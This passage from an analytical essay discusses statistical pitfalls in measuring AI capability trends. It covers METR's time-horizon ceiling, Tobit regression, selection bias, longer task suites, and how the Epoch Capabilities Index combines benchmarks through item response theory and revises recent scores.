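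Dropping the last model would also have given the right answer here, because the other three lie on the true line. The lower bound matters more when they don't. Suppose the first three measurements are 1, 4 and 4 hours, and the fourth model again exceeds 16. A line fitted to the first three has a doubling time of 6 months and predicts 10 hours for the fourth model, which is below the 16 hours it is known to exceed. Tobit regression, with the same *σ*, gives a doubling time of 4.5 months and a prediction of about 17 hours.

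The method corrects the bias from the ceiling, but it can't recover the missing measurement. In the first example, the fitted line puts the last model at 64 hours, and would do so whether the true value was 20 hours or 200. If progress had slowed or accelerated in the last six months, the data would look the same. Even if the trend is straight, three measured points with this much noise give a 95% interval of roughly 23 to 180 hours for the line at month 18.

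Tobit regression also needs a clearly defined limit, which METR's suite doesn't have. The interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, so even "at least 16" is uncertain. An analyst with the raw results could avoid choosing a limit by fitting the trend to every model's successes and failures on every task. A model that solved nearly everything would then add evidence for a high horizon, even if its exact horizon couldn't be estimated.

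### Dropping models beyond the range

Leaving out every model that measures above 16 hours is simpler, but it selects models by their luck once the measurements are noisy. METR says that the choice of tasks often makes its estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which corresponds to a standard error of about half a doubling. With that much noise, and a rule that keeps only measurements below 16 hours, the results would be:

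| True horizon | Chance of keeping the model | Typical measurement if kept |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 98% | 7.8 hours |
| 16 hours | 50% | 12.1 hours |
| 32 hours | 2% | 14.1 hours |

After the analyst removes every capped value, the models left near the limit are the ones whose measurements came out too low, so the fitted trend bends downwards at the end. The analyst can avoid this by ending the trend at a date well before any model approached the limit, because the cutoff then doesn't depend on any one model's result. But the trend won't cover the models people most want to know about.

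A publication policy can have a similar effect. METR publishes a horizon only once it is confident in the estimate, and warns that its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models. As of August 2026, the list had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. METR cites limited capacity, so the ceiling may not be the reason. But if the strongest models are the hardest to measure reliably, this policy makes them the most likely to be missing.

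### Adding longer tasks

Only harder tasks can supply the missing information. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

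*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they show how the old suite's 16-hour limit could have hidden recent growth. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Astra came out seven months later. Recording Astra at 16 hours would imply a doubling time of 17 months between the two models, while recording it at 40 hours would imply about four months, assuming the two suites give comparable results.

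To check that assumption, an evaluator has to run some of the same models on both suites. In an earlier switch to a larger suite, in January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and the new horizons were generally within the old intervals. Some of the other 19 models were no longer available. If a new suite gave 50% longer horizons for the same models and the analyst used it only for new releases, the switch alone would look like more than two months of progress.

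Long tasks also take a lot of expert time to calibrate. Timing three successful human attempts at each of 20 tasks that take 64 hours would require 3,840 hours of work, about two years for one person. As tasks get longer, it also becomes less clear which ones belong in the suite. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. Different reasonable choices of long tasks could therefore produce quite different trends.

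The open-ended tasks in the new suite suggest that this matters. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models can evidently complete very long tasks with checkable answers but fail at work that requires judgement.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins its benchmarks through item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who have taken different exams. Each model *m* has an ability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

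*score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))*

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Much weaker models score near zero and much stronger ones near 100%, so a benchmark is informative only about models in between.

Models tested on more than one benchmark let us put the benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.2 per point of ability. On the easier one, model X scores 50% and model Y scores 88%, which puts Y 10 points above X. On the harder one, Y scores 12% and model Z scores 50%, which puts Z 10 points above Y. So Z is 20 points above X, although X and Z were never tested on the same benchmark.

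Epoch AI currently fits the model to 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 AI models. Before fitting, it rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. If it knows some items are faulty, it also raises scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. For example, about 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 had errors, so a score of 40% there becomes about 70%.

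For the strongest models, the index depends on the smaller number of benchmarks that those models haven't saturated. MMLU and GSM8K are still among the 59 benchmarks, but they barely distinguish the top models from one another. With a slope of 0.2, a model needs 3.5 more points of ability to raise its score from 98% to 99%, and a one-point gain in score may be noise.

A new hard benchmark doesn't solve this immediately, because its difficulty and slope are uncertain until several models score in the middle of its range. Suppose a model with an ability of 150 scores 10% on a new test of 50 problems. If the slope is 0.2, the test's difficulty is 161. If it is 0.1, the difficulty is 172. A later model that scores 50% could therefore have an ability of 161 or 172. Testing a weaker model, with an ability of 145, does little to settle the slope, because its expected score is 4% if the slope is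 0.2 and 6% if it is 0.1, a difference of about one problem.

The index also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Epoch AI acknowledges is an oversimplification. The assumption matters most when few hard benchmarks remain. If most of them test mathematics, a model that improves only at mathematics will seem to have improved in general.

An analyst can still use the index to estimate horizons that METR can't measure, by fitting the relationship between ECI scores and horizons in older models and extending it to newer ones. METR's time horizons are one of the index's 59 benchmarks, so the two measures aren't fully independent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such extrapolations dramatically overestimate the length of real research tasks that models can complete. He points to OpenAI's internal data, where the length of task completed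 with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is good evidence against reading an extrapolated horizon as a measure of real work, but it doesn't show that the models would have fallen short on METR's own, tidier tasks.

### How later data revise the newest scores

All the scores come from one joint fit, so adding benchmarks or models can change the scores of older models. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates from data up to December 2025 with its later ones, which run past July 2026. The ranges are 90% intervals.

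| Model | Released in 2025 | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November | 153.99 (151.5–158.4) | 153.06 (151.3–155.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 149.93 (146.6–152.6) | 149.97 (148.0–152.7) |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December | 152.03 (149.0–157.0) | 153.31 (151.7–155.1) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December | 152.88 (149.8–156.6) | 151.73 (150.5–153.4) |

The earlier fit also included some models from before 2023, so the comparison isn't exact. All four revised estimates fall well within the original intervals, and three of the intervals have shrunk by about half. But Gemini 3 Pro was almost 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the first table and is 0.25 points behind in the second. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, that swing equals about two months of progress.

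The long-run trend is less sensitive. For the 13 models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, an error of 2 points in the last score would change the slope by less than half a point a year. Errors shared by several recent models would change the slope more, and they are plausible because those models' scores depend on the same few hard benchmarks. If the last three scores were all 2 points too high, the slope would be too steep by about 1.1 points a year.

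A recent change in the speed of progress is much harder to detect. Epoch AI found in simulations that it could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But at 14 points a year, three months at double speed would put the frontier only 3.5 points above its old trend, not much more than the 2.2-point swing between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. When Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the real data up to December 2025, it excluded the first and last tenths of the dates. Its best estimate was April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Excluding the ends makes sense while the newest scores are still likely to move, but it means the method couldn't have found a change in the last few months of the record. Recalculating the index with only the data available at earlier dates, as in the cutoff check for lifespans, would show how often an apparent change at the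 end remains once later data are added.

Including the newest models can change the estimated rate of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), used Anthropic's own benchmark index to estimate that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic had earlier reported a factor of 1.7, and METR attributed the difference to including new models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. The two estimates are compatible, since the 95% interval for the higher one is 1.5 to 2.8. METR also warned that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration even if the newest scores were accurate.
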